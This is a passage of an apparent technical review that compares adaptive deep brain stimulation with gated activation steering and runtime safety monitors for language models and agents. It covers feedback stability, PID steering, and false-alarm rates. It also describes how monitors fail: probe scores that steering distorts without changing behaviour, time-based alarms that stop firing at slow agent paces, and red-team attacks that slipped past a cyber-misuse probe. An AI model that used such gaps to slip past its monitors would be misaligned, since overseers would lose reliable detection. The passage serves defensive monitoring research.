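Average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant increase. Ratings of general movement rose from 5.5 to 6.2, which narrowly missed significance. Dyskinesia and tremor barely changed. Patients completed fewer of the questionnaires on adaptive DBS (50% versus 59%), which could have affected the averages if they were more likely to answer on good days.

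Six of the eight patients chose to stay on adaptive DBS. One went back to continuous DBS before set-up was complete because the visits seemed too much trouble for the likely benefit, and another did so because of persistent walking problems. Set-up took almost eight visits on average. Problems during set-up included slurred speech, worse dyskinesia and periods of too little stimulation. Some of these problems arose because movement had distorted the brain signal.

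The settings in this study help explain why adaptive DBS saves so little energy. Among patients who kept the same stimulation contact, continuous DBS had averaged 2.04 milliamps, while the lower and upper adaptive limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 milliamps. Because energy use depends on the square of the current, stimulation at the lower limit uses about 30% less energy than continuous DBS, and stimulation at the upper limit uses about 25% more. A patient who spent more than about 54% of the time at the upper limit would therefore use more energy than on continuous DBS.

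### Stimulation that changes when the patient walks

Walking problems often persist on both continuous and beta-based adaptive DBS, partly because the best current for walking can differ from the best current for sitting still. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (Scafa, de Seta and colleagues, 2026) studied four people with these walking problems. Two walked better with less current and two with more, but the change generally made something else worse. For one participant, a higher current reduced freezing, in which the feet seem stuck to the floor, but stiffened the neck and impaired speech.

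The researchers looked for a frequency band in each person's brain signal that distinguished walking from sitting, and programmed the stimulator to change the current when that signal crossed a threshold. The participant with freezing completed a walking circuit six times under each condition, and froze in all six runs on continuous DBS and in one of the six on activity-dependent DBS. Symptoms at rest remained under control, and the researchers reported no adverse effects.

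Participants and raters were blinded where possible. But the trial had only four participants, who each used the system outside the laboratory for 17 to 41 minutes, so it is a test of feasibility. Two had already tried beta-based adaptive DBS. One went back to continuous DBS after a few weeks, and the other was satisfied overall but kept raising the current by hand to walk.

Other teams have timed stimulation more finely. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, describe a system that changes the current on one side of the brain each time the opposite leg swings forward. In a double-blind crossover trial with five people, it reduced falls compared with continuous DBS and did not worsen overall motor control. Koeglsperger and colleagues mention a small pilot study in which stimulation triggered by long bursts of beta activity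 improved gait only about as much as continuous DBS did.

When a trial compares adaptive DBS with a patient's usual setting, any gain could come from better timing or from a better average dose. *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* separates the two by setting the continuous current to the average that adaptive DBS had delivered, then testing both in random order under blinded conditions. This control serves much the same purpose as a rate-matched random gate for a language model.

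### Three claims, and what they mean for models

Supporters of adaptive DBS make three claims for it, each with different evidence. The first is that it controls symptoms better than fixed stimulation. Small blinded trials support this, and the dual-threshold results from ADAPT-PD are consistent with it. The claim is plausible for some patients, especially those whose needs change a lot during the day, but nobody has confirmed it in a large blinded trial.

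ADAPT-PD gives more support to the claim that adaptive DBS works about as well with less stimulation, at least for patients who tolerate it. But the trial counted a loss of up to two hours a day as "about as well", and the energy saving was small.

The claim that adaptive DBS has fewer side effects has the weakest support. Dyskinesia hardly changed in ADAPT-PD or in the study by Busch and colleagues, which did not measure speech problems systematically. Some patients in ADAPT-PD said that it helped them manage side effects, but the trial's measures of dyskinesia and voice don't confirm this.

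For language models, this last claim matters most. Adding a vector to a model's activations takes very little computation, so there is no battery to save, and a lower dose is useful only if it does less damage to the model's other abilities. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments on models, and the DBS trials provide almost none.

Gating may also have little advantage over a fixed dose in Parkinson's disease. In ADAPT-PD, beta power was above the threshold 40% of the time in the single-threshold mode. By the earlier formula, TPR²/D, even a perfect detector with a duty cycle of 40% would have at most 2.5 times the net benefit of a fixed dose, compared with about 74 times in the example where one prompt in a thousand was risky. This is a rough guide, because the stimulator never switches off and its side effects may not follow the formula's square law. Still, modest results in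 a condition with symptoms for much of the day are weak evidence against gating a rare failure in a chatbot.

Continuous DBS is also harder to improve on than most fixed edits to a model. A clinician adjusts it to one patient and can change it at the next visit, whereas an operator usually applies the same steering strength to every user and request. The walking studies suggest that adaptation should help most where different situations need different doses.

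ADAPT-PD left out patients who had no usable brain signal, and a developer could easily do something similar by reporting gated steering only for the behaviours where a probe worked well. A fair test would count every behaviour the developer set out to control, including those for which the gate never worked.

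## Does the feedback loop stay stable?

A gate that takes new readings while its own edits are active can oscillate. It may apply too strong an edit, stop when the reading falls, and start again when the reading rises. A fixed edit can be too strong or too weak, but it can't oscillate, because its strength doesn't change in response to its effects. The risk of oscillation depends on how strongly and quickly the intervention responds, and on whether the sensor still works while the intervention is on. We can learn little about this risk from the average results of the adaptive deep brain stimulation trials.

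### A worked example

Suppose a probe produces a risk score x at each step, and the score follows this rule:

x(next) = 0.9x + 0.2

At each step, the score keeps 90% of its previous value and gains 0.2 from a disturbance, such as a user who keeps returning to a dangerous subject. Without intervention, the score settles at 2, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2. The operator wants to hold it at 1.

Language models also carry effects from one step to the next. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that adding a direction to a model's activations affected later activations and the output for about 32 tokens. In the worked example, about 3% of a push remains after 32 steps.

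A fixed push that subtracts 0.1 at every step holds the score at exactly 1. But if the disturbance rises to 0.3, the score settles at 2 again, because the push stays at 0.1.

A proportional push grows with the error. Whenever x is above 1, it subtracts g(x − 1), where g is the gain. With g = 0.4, the score settles at 1.2, or at 1.4 if the disturbance rises to 0.3. The proportional push therefore handles the change much better than the fixed push, which did better under the conditions it was tuned for. The proportional push can never bring the score to 1, because at 1 the push would be zero. Engineers call the remaining gap the steady-state error.

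A higher gain shrinks this error but can make the loop unstable. At each step, the score's distance from its resting level is multiplied by 0.9 − g:

- Below g = 0.9, the score approaches its resting level smoothly.
- Between 0.9 and 1.9, it jumps past that level each time, which is called overshoot, but the jumps get smaller.
- Above 1.9, the jumps no longer die out. They stay bounded only because the push switches off below 1.

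Delay lowers the limit on g. If the measurement is one step late, the multipliers are the solutions of λ² − 0.9λ + g = 0. Their product is g, so the loop is stable only if g is below 1. Even at g = 0.4, a score that starts at 2 now drops to 1.07 before settling at 1.2. A monitor that scores each sentence only after the model has finished writing it would cause this kind of delay.

An on-off push is simpler but never settles. Suppose the rule subtracts 0.5 whenever x is above 1 and nothing otherwise. From 1.1, the score goes to 0.69, 0.82, 0.94 and 1.05, when the push fires again. The score moves toward 2 with the push off and toward −3 with it on, so it keeps crossing the threshold, and the push fires once every four or five steps. The average score, about 0.85, is acceptable, but a language model under this rule would keep alternating between steered and unsteered tokens.

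Hysteresis reduces the switching by using two thresholds. If the push starts when the score rises above 1 and stops only when the score falls below 0.6, it starts every seven or eight steps instead of every four or five. However, the score swings more widely, now falling to about 0.3. Dual-threshold stimulators instead hold the current steady between their two thresholds.

A latch, such as the one in CAST, stops the push from switching on and off by keeping it on once it has started. A latched push of 0.5 would drive the score towards −3, far beyond what the operator wanted. After its first trigger, a latched gate is a fixed intervention, so its strength needs to be chosen as carefully as that of any other fixed intervention.

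To remove the steady-state error, a controller needs a record of past errors. Suppose it adds an integral term, 0.1 times the running total of past errors, to the proportional push, and both terms count scores below 1 as negative errors. The total keeps changing until the score is exactly 1, so the score can settle only there. But the total built up while the score was above 1 takes time to shrink, so a score that starts at 2 drops to 0.84 before returning to 1. A derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, can reduce this overshoot by weakening the push while the score is falling quickly.

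| Rule | Score with disturbance 0.2 | Score with disturbance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 2 | 3 |
| Fixed push of 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional push, g = 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| On-off push of 0.5 | Swings between 0.6 and 1.1 | Swings between 0.7 and 1.2 |
| Proportional and integral | 1 | 1 |

### PID Steering: control across layers

Nguyen and colleagues use all three terms to build steering vectors. The error at layer k, written r(k), is the average activation for prompts with the wanted behaviour minus the average for prompts with the unwanted one. The steering vector for the layer is

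u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The three constants are the proportional, integral and derivative gains. In the sequential version of the method, the researchers measure r(k) with the earlier layers already steered, so the vector for layer 12 accounts for the effects of the edits at lower layers. This is real feedback, but it ends before deployment, and the vectors are fixed at runtime.

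Ordinary difference-of-means steering corresponds to the proportional term alone, so by this analysis it should leave a steady-state error. The researchers tested this on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and on Qwen2.5 3B. Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed the remaining error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

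#### What the stability guarantee assumes

The paper's guarantee is that bounded disturbances lead to bounded errors, and that the effect of the starting error fades from layer to layer. It rests on several assumptions:

- No layer stretches a small difference between activations by more than a factor M.
- The disturbances are bounded. They include the differences between prompts and the error from treating each layer as a straight-line function near the wanted activations.
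- The gains are the same at every layer.

For proportional and integral control together, the stability condition is q + Mh < 1, where q is an upper bound on how much of the error remains after a layer under the proportional term, and h is the integral gain.

The published proof of this condition has a sign error. It tracks only the sizes of the errors, using an equation that should read λ² − (q + 1)λ + (q − Mh) = 0, but the paper has q + Mh as the last term. The corrected equation has a solution above 1 for any positive h, so the argument doesn't establish stability. In one dimension, with identical layers, the condition does ensure stability if each layer also preserves the error's sign. If layers reversed it, the integral term would push the wrong way. The theorem doesn't state this extra assumption, though the paper reports evidence that makes it plausible, since errors at different layers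 point in broadly similar directions.

Even a repaired guarantee would cover only the average error on the training prompts. The error on an individual prompt could still be far from that average, and the theorem does not cover whether the model drifts after 500 tokens. It also applies only after enough layers, and a real model may have too few for the error to settle.

#### Results on toxicity and image style

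The researchers tested toxicity on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results over ten runs. In the table, "separate" means they calculated each layer's vector without steering the earlier layers.

| Share of toxic output, by classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Proportional, separate | 1.12% | 1.78% |
| Proportional, sequential | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| PID, sequential | 0.51% | 0.72% |

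Measuring the effect of earlier edits improved results more than adding the integral and derivative terms did, especially on Gemma. The reported ranges for the last two rows overlap, so the extra gain from PID is less certain. PID also slightly reduced MMLU accuracy on Gemma, to 51.3%, compared with 51.8% for sequential proportional steering and 53.1% for the unsteered model.

The gains affected the model's behaviour much as the theory predicts. On Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. High integral gains sometimes made the results worse, particularly without a proportional term, and a small derivative gain prevented this.

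The researchers also steered an image generator, FLUX.1 Schnell, towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. At medium strengths, PID produced more of the style than proportional steering, but its images matched the original description slightly less well. These results suggest that control theory can help build better fixed vectors. The experiments did not test whether a loop running during a conversation would be stable.

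### Closed-loop control of a robot arm

Babu and colleagues close the loop at runtime. They tested PID controllers for height and speed, and a second type of controller trained by reinforcement learning. The trained controller earned rewards both for moving the arm higher or faster and for completing the task.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the robot succeeded 71.4% of the time without steering. With a constant steering strength of 20, success fell to 27.4% when the aim was more height and to 1.8% when it was more speed. The PID controller kept success at 71% for height and 72.5% for speed, and the trained controller raised it to 73.9% and 76.1%.

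In one task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave. Under constant steering, it lifted the mug so high that the mug hit the top of the microwave. The trained controller reduced the steering strength while the mug was going in, and the robot completed the task.

But the controllers had very little effect on the arm's height or speed. The PID controller changed average height by less than half a centimetre in each of the four groups of tasks, and average speed by about half a centimetre per second or less. Its speed target was 30 centimetres per second, far above the 11 to 18 measured without steering. A weak constant strength of 5 also kept success at about 71% for height and 72% for speed, so the PID controller did about as well as weak fixed steering on these tasks. The trained controller succeeded more often than either, but it didn't clearly make the arm move higher or faster.

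Another set of simulated tasks, based on BridgeData V2, gives clearer evidence. The height measure here combines how far the arm rose above a threshold with how long it stayed there.

| Steering | Height measure | Success, height | Speed (cm/s) | Success, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 40% | 16.9 | 40% |
| Constant, strength 20 | 48.0 | 12.5% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 47.3 | 46% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
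| Trained controller | 48.1 | 47.6% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

For height, both controllers achieved nearly all of the gain from constant steering, or slightly more, without its loss of success. For speed, PID achieved about a quarter of the gain from constant steering, and the trained controller achieved about half.

This comparison included only one constant strength, 20, which had already proved too high on LIBERO. Comparing each controller with a constant strength equal to its average strength would show how much varying the strength over time contributed. The trained controller also had an advantage that has little to do with feedback, because the researchers trained a separate version for each task and rewarded it for success.

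The robot results show that a runtime feedback loop can work when the target is measurable. The simulator supplies the arm's exact height at every step, so the controller can check whether the arm has reached its target height, whereas a probe for deception or harmful intent supplies only an estimate.

### Monitors that run on the wrong clock

The worked example used evenly spaced steps, but an AI agent may take a second to read a file and several minutes to run a test suite or wait for a person's approval. A monitor that discounts old evidence at a fixed rate per second will therefore behave very differently from one deployment to another.

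In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) studied a monitor that estimates an agent's "frustration" from events such as errors. The score decays towards its normal level with a half-life of 150 seconds, and an alarm fires at every action where the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, each 25 to 59 actions long, and changed only the time between actions.

| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run | Median alarms per run, upward crossings only |
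|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

At a fast pace, the alarm stayed on almost permanently once the score reached the threshold. When the agent took the same actions at a slow pace, the alarm almost never fired.

The reason is easy to calculate for a simpler monitor from the same paper, which adds 0.15 to its score for each error and has the same half-life. With 60 seconds between actions, 76% of the score remains after each step, so even if every action failed, the score would level off at 0.15 / 0.24, or about 0.62, which is too low to trigger the alarm. With 1.5 seconds between actions, more than 99% remains, and an error in about one action in 30 is enough to keep the average score at the threshold.

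Modgil tested two remedies. The first, a monitor that subtracts a fixed amount per action rather than per second, gave exactly the same alarms at every pace. The second kept the original score but used hysteresis, so it fired when the score rose past 0.7 and couldn't fire again until the score dropped below 0.5. It fired between zero and three times per run in every condition. This prevents the constant alarm, but a single alarm can't also control how long an edit stays on.

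In five live runs with a small, fast model, the median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds, which put this monitor in the constant-alarm range. Modgil first generalised this result to autonomous coding, then withdrew that claim in a later correction. A production system using frontier models was slower, and its sessions were too short for the score to reach its maximum. An operator who connected such a monitor to a steering edit might therefore get a nearly fixed intervention in one product and none in another, and would need to log the time between actions to know which.

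### When the edit changes the reading

Suppose that the probe in the worked example, which has been accurate so far, reads 0.1 too low whenever the push is on. With the proportional push at g = 0.4, the true score now settles at 1.28, up from 1.2, while the reading drops to 1.18. The operator sees a slight improvement when the true risk has gone up. Feedback can correct for disturbances but not for an error in its own sensor, so adding the integral term wouldn't remove the error. It would bring the reading to exactly 1 and leave the true score at 1.1.

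Activation steering can easily make a probe's score misleading. Researchers usually fit a probe on unsteered activations, but at runtime the controller may have to apply it to steered ones, and steering can change the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows that an intervention can raise a probe's score without reliably improving the model's answers. Its author had a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct, and tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make correct answers more likely. One was to push along the probe's own weights, which by construction raises the score at the point of the edit. None of the seven consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small and could have missed a modest benefit.

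DSAS has a gate at every layer it steers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that they fit these gates on unmodified activations, whereas at runtime each gate receives activations that earlier layers have already steered. They argue that an activation already pushed away from the unwanted region gets a lower score and so a weaker edit, and they note that they measured all their results with steering on.

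The reductions in toxicity are good evidence that the mismatch doesn't have to ruin the method, because they were measured in the model's output and so already include any harm the mismatch did. But a low score at a later layer could mean that the earlier edit worked, or that it moved the activation to where the probe no longer detects the toxicity. The gate will weaken the intervention in both cases. The results support DSAS on the models and strengths the researchers tested, but they don't make the gate's readings reliable evidence that a particular answer is safe.

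Another option is to train the probe on steered activations. Fan and colleagues tried this for a related task, predicting early in an answer whether steering would turn out too weak, successful or too strong. The best probe on a single steered activation did about as well as their predictor, SteerBoost, on familiar concepts, but fell well behind on new ones. SteerBoost compares steered and unsteered activations across several tokens and layers, so it measures what the edit changed, but it also requires running the model without the edit.

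A simpler protection is to place the probe below the lowest edited layer. Activations there depend only on the text and on unedited layers, so the edit can affect the probe only through the words the model has already written. Engineers can therefore measure somewhere the edit doesn't directly affect, which surgeons often can't do. This placement won't suit every behaviour, because some may be hard to detect so early in the network.

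### How adaptive stimulators have been misled

In adaptive DBS, the clearest reported failures come from movement and the heartbeat. Movement is more dangerous because it can create a vicious circle. Involuntary movements disturb the recording in a way that looks like strong beta activity, so the device delivers more current, which can make the movements worse.

Busch and colleagues saw periods of dyskinesia in four of their eight patients while they were adjusting the settings, even though stimulation was following the signal properly. They warn that movement artefacts may be responsible in such cases. In one patient, a test in the clinic confirmed that the rise in the signal during walking was mainly an artefact. The team made three changes:

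- They used the signal from only one side of the brain, where the artefacts were weaker.
- They lowered the upper limit on the current.
- They required the signal to stay high for 3.6 seconds before the current could rise, so that brief disturbances had less effect.

The last remedy adds delay, which makes a fast loop less stable. The delay is acceptable here because the dual-threshold rule already changes the current over minutes.

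In six of the 16 brain hemispheres in the study, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit at the first follow-up visit, so the nominally adaptive device was delivering a constant dose. For one patient, the team raised the two thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500 so that the current would vary again.

*Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose stimulator was responding to his heartbeat. Surgeons had placed it on the left side of his chest, nearer the heart, to avoid interfering with his tennis forehand. The recording showed regular peaks at 89 per minute. In single-threshold mode these peaks repeatedly triggered stimulation, and in dual-threshold mode they influenced the current more slowly.

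The doctors found the cause by asking him to raise his arms, which moves the device away from the heart. The peaks shrank, and in dual-threshold mode the current fell too. They recommend doing this test before turning on adaptive stimulation. Long-term recordings may miss the problem, because both the heart's activity and beta power fall at night and rise during the day. They also note that some patients might do well with stimulation guided by the heart's signal, so a good clinical result doesn't prove that the sensor is reading the brain.

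The stimulator's own pulses can also contaminate the signal. *Artifact characterization and mitigation techniques during concurrent sensing and stimulation* tested currents of 2 to 5.3 milliamps in three people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. At high currents, the signal changed too fast for the recorder to follow, and the artefact widened from 147–153 cycles per second to 140–180. *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology* warns that such artefacts could falsely trigger an adaptive device. But the maximum current in its own patients, 2.5 to 3 milliamps, was only about half the level at which problems begin with badly matched electrodes.

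Engineers have several ways to limit this contamination. *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* gives a checklist that includes better filter settings, better-matched electrodes and "blanking", in which the device ignores its input around each pulse. The paper also reports that updated settings reduced the artefacts in a patient's implant. Blanking resembles taking a probe's reading from an unsteered run of the model.

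According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, the safeguards in today's devices (limits on the current, smoothing of the signal and waiting periods between changes) don't adequately protect against movement or outside interference. An artefact can also suppress stimulation that a patient needs.

*Diurnal modulation of subthalamic beta oscillatory power in Parkinson's disease patients* proposes two further protections. Clinicians should set limits so that no artefact, however long, can push stimulation to a dangerous or poorly tolerated level. The device could also switch to a constant level that the patient is known to tolerate when its readings are extreme or suspicious. Similarly, a language-model gate could switch to a modest, already tested fixed edit when its readings leave the range seen during calibration. The operator would still have to validate that edit, so a triggered design with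 this protection needs the testing for both triggered and fixed interventions.

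## False triggers, and when acting on an alarm helps

A gate with a clean sensor and a stable loop will still sometimes fire in a safe conversation. How much this matters depends on how rare risky conversations are and how much harm each false trigger does.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is risky, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it would do the following:

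| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Triggers | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 triggers are correct, or about 0.9%. Catching the five missed risky conversations would barely change this figure. To make half of the triggers correct, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095%, or one false trigger per 10,500 safe conversations.

This gate could still have up to 89 times the net benefit of a fixed edit by the earlier formula, TPR²/D, but only if a false trigger does no more harm than the edit's ordinary side effects. If each trigger ends the conversation or sends it to a human reviewer, 10,000 false triggers are a serious problem.

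### Many readings in one conversation

The table assumes one decision per conversation, but a gate that reads every token makes thousands. In the earlier example with independent errors, 63% of 1,000-token replies had at least one false trigger. To cut that to 1%, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% per token instead of 0.1%. For a 100,000-token agent session, the rate would have to be a hundred times lower still.

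One remedy is to pool evidence across tokens before deciding. Suppose a probe's scores on safe text follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so that 0.1% of scores exceed it. The average of four independent scores has half the standard deviation, so the same threshold is 6.2 standard deviations above the mean, and false triggers almost disappear. Real gains are much smaller because neighbouring tokens have similar scores. Averaging can also hide a harmful passage shorter than the averaging window, and it adds delay.

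Another remedy is to run a second, slower classifier only on the triggers. If it confirmed 90% of the correct triggers in the table and 5% of the false ones, precision would rise from 0.9% to about 15%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both react to the same alarming words.

### A probe for cyber misuse

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe from a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. The probe reads the activations of a large model called Beam and updates an internal state at every token, so each score reflects the whole conversation so far.

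The researchers trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation. Within each chunk, the tokens with the highest scores counted most. On safe chunks, this trained the probe to lower the score peaks that would otherwise cause false alarms. The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of whole benign conversations in a validation set, since a single false flag can interrupt a long session.

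At this setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. How often it flagged safe traffic depended heavily on what that traffic was:

| Safe traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Benign conversations in the main test set | 5.44% |
| Benign questions about cybersecurity | 5.73% |

With thresholds from the same calibration, the false-positive rate was about ten times higher for cybersecurity questions than for coding sessions. Most users would rarely set off a false trigger, but cybersecurity defenders would do so often because their requests resemble an attacker's. A single false-positive rate for all traffic would hide this difference.

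Even a false-trigger rate of 0.56% is high when misuse is rare. If one coding session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe caught 93% of those, only about 1.6% of its triggers would be correct. A stricter setting flagged only 0.09% of the coding sessions. On a separate set of harmful requests, Alfano and colleagues found that this setting lowered the share caught from 78.7% to 67.6%. If it still caught two-thirds of the harmful coding sessions, about 7% of its triggers would be correct.

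Carrying evidence forward did little to reduce false alarms in these tests. A simpler probe that scored each token separately flagged 0.65% of the coding sessions, which is within the margin of error of the recurrent probe's rate. The recurrent probe's main advantage was in locating the harmful part of a conversation. That matters for a triggered edit because the operator wants steering to stop once the model is giving a harmless reply.

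The researchers also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had carried out against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the reply fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, and one that did would probably find more gaps. These tests measured only detection, so they don't show what would happen if each alarm triggered a steering edit.

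### Setting a limit on false alarms

An operator can also choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and derive the threshold from it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a monitor that reads a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on n safe conversations and takes the highest value for which

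(number of false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable share of safe conversations with a false alarm. The rule counts whole conversations, so correlation between the scores of neighbouring tokens doesn't affect it. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, the rule allows nine false alarms.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a bad threshold, but it usually needs more data. Both versions hold only if future conversations resemble the ones used for calibration.

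Under this formula, a stricter limit also requires more calibration data. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms during calibration, n must be at least 1/ε − 1. The 0.0095% limit in the opening example would require more than 10,500 safe conversations. Schirmer and colleagues used much looser limits, from 5% to 50% in one of their tests.

On mathematics problems, this single threshold caught roughly as many wrong answers as a sequential test, which accumulates evidence over many steps, with a comparable guarantee. It also caught them earlier, about halfway through the answer. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers, but with a general-purpose one they caught fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in another dataset. A limit on false alarms does not determine how many risky cases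 the monitor will miss.

### Betting on a failure

Sequential tests can use a betting rule, which treats evidence like a gambler's money. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, applied one to AI agents that work for hundreds of steps. Their monitor checks a set of conditions at each step, such as repeated failed actions, and records X = 1 if the conditions are met and X = 0 if they aren't. The evidence E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it:

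E(new) = E(old) × e^(sX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^s)

Here p₀ is a reference rate, chosen so that successful runs rarely meet the conditions at a higher rate, and s is the size of the bet. The system intervenes when the evidence, E, reaches 1/α. If the chance of meeting the conditions is at most p₀ at each step, E doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many times the monitor checks.

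In the coding experiment, p₀ was 0.78, s was about 0.33 and α was 0.01, so the evidence had to reach 100 to raise an alarm. Each step that met the conditions multiplied the evidence by about 1.07, and any other step multiplied it by about 0.77. An alarm therefore took at least 73 steps. A rule this slow may suit an agent wasting hours of computation, but it would be useless against a harmful answer that takes only a few sentences.

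If the reference rate is known, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus the share of successful runs that exceed the reference rate, which is 1% + 10% = 11% with the paper's settings. The bound is looser here because the system learned its rule from a limited number of runs. In testing, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. That is a false-alarm rate of 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

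About 91% of the stops were correct, largely because most runs were failing anyway. If only 1% of runs failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the stops would be correct.

The monitor saved 34% of the tokens, and the success rate among the runs it allowed to finish rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. But the number of successful runs fell from 22 to 19. Stopping a failing run saves tokens but doesn't complete the task, and each false alarm stopped a run that would have produced working code. A steering edit tries to correct the failure, so how often the edit works matters as much as how accurate the detector is.

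### When intervening makes an agent worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when a rescue attempt is worthwhile. Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its tasks without any intervention. With the intervention system running, a share r of those failures become successes, which is the recovery rate. But a share d of the tasks it would have completed become failures, which is the disruption rate. The success rate changes by

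pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention disrupts successful runs at the same rate as it recovers failing ones, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

The researchers trained a small critic model to predict failure from an agent's steps so far, and its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows success rates without intervention and with the best of these four versions.

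| Agent | HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervention cut MiniMax's success on HotPotQA by about 26 points, even though the critic had an AUROC of 0.90 on that agent's runs. MiniMax recovered from only 12% of interventions, and its disruption rate was 7.3 times its recovery rate. By the formula, intervention would help only if MiniMax failed on more than 88% of tasks, but it failed on 36%.

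Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. After a rollback, it would abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which could set off more interventions.

Agents usually failed on ALFWorld, so there were fewer successful runs to disrupt. In a pilot of 50 tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The disruption estimate is rough because the pilot had so few successes. These rates gave a threshold of 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test, the best version gained a statistically significant 2.8 points.

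The study also included a rate-matched random gate, which intervened as often as the critic but at random. Most steering papers lack this control. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% with the random gate. Most of the harm therefore came from intervening at all. Even a perfect predictor, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have added just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points.

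#### What this means for a steering edit

Undoing an action and adding a warning are different from activation steering, so these disruption rates don't carry over to steering edits. The condition does, and it becomes more useful with the detector's errors written out. Let u be the chance that an edit rescues a risky case, and v the chance that it spoils a safe one. If a rescue and a spoiled answer count equally, a gate helps when

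π × TPR × u > (1 − π) × FPR × v

In the opening example, there are 95 correct triggers for every 9,999 false ones, so v must be below 0.95% of u. If a harmful answer and a spoiled one are equally bad, an edit that prevents harmful answers in 90% of the risky conversations it changes can spoil at most 0.86% of the safe ones. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad, the limit rises to 86%. A developer can estimate v by forcing the gate open on safe prompts and counting the answers that get worse.

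An edit can also pass this test and be nearly useless. Davaripour's shutdown edit did no harm when triggered falsely, but it rarely changed the model's choice.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the harm from false alarms by testing monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm will fail. An alarm stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. This saves time if the robot was going to fail and wastes time otherwise.

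They measured cost in resets and valued the time of a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset. Stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × (TPR × S / C)

Here p is again the failure rate, S is the time saved by stopping a failing attempt early, and C is the time lost to a false alarm. That loss includes the time for the reset and a new attempt, minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken.

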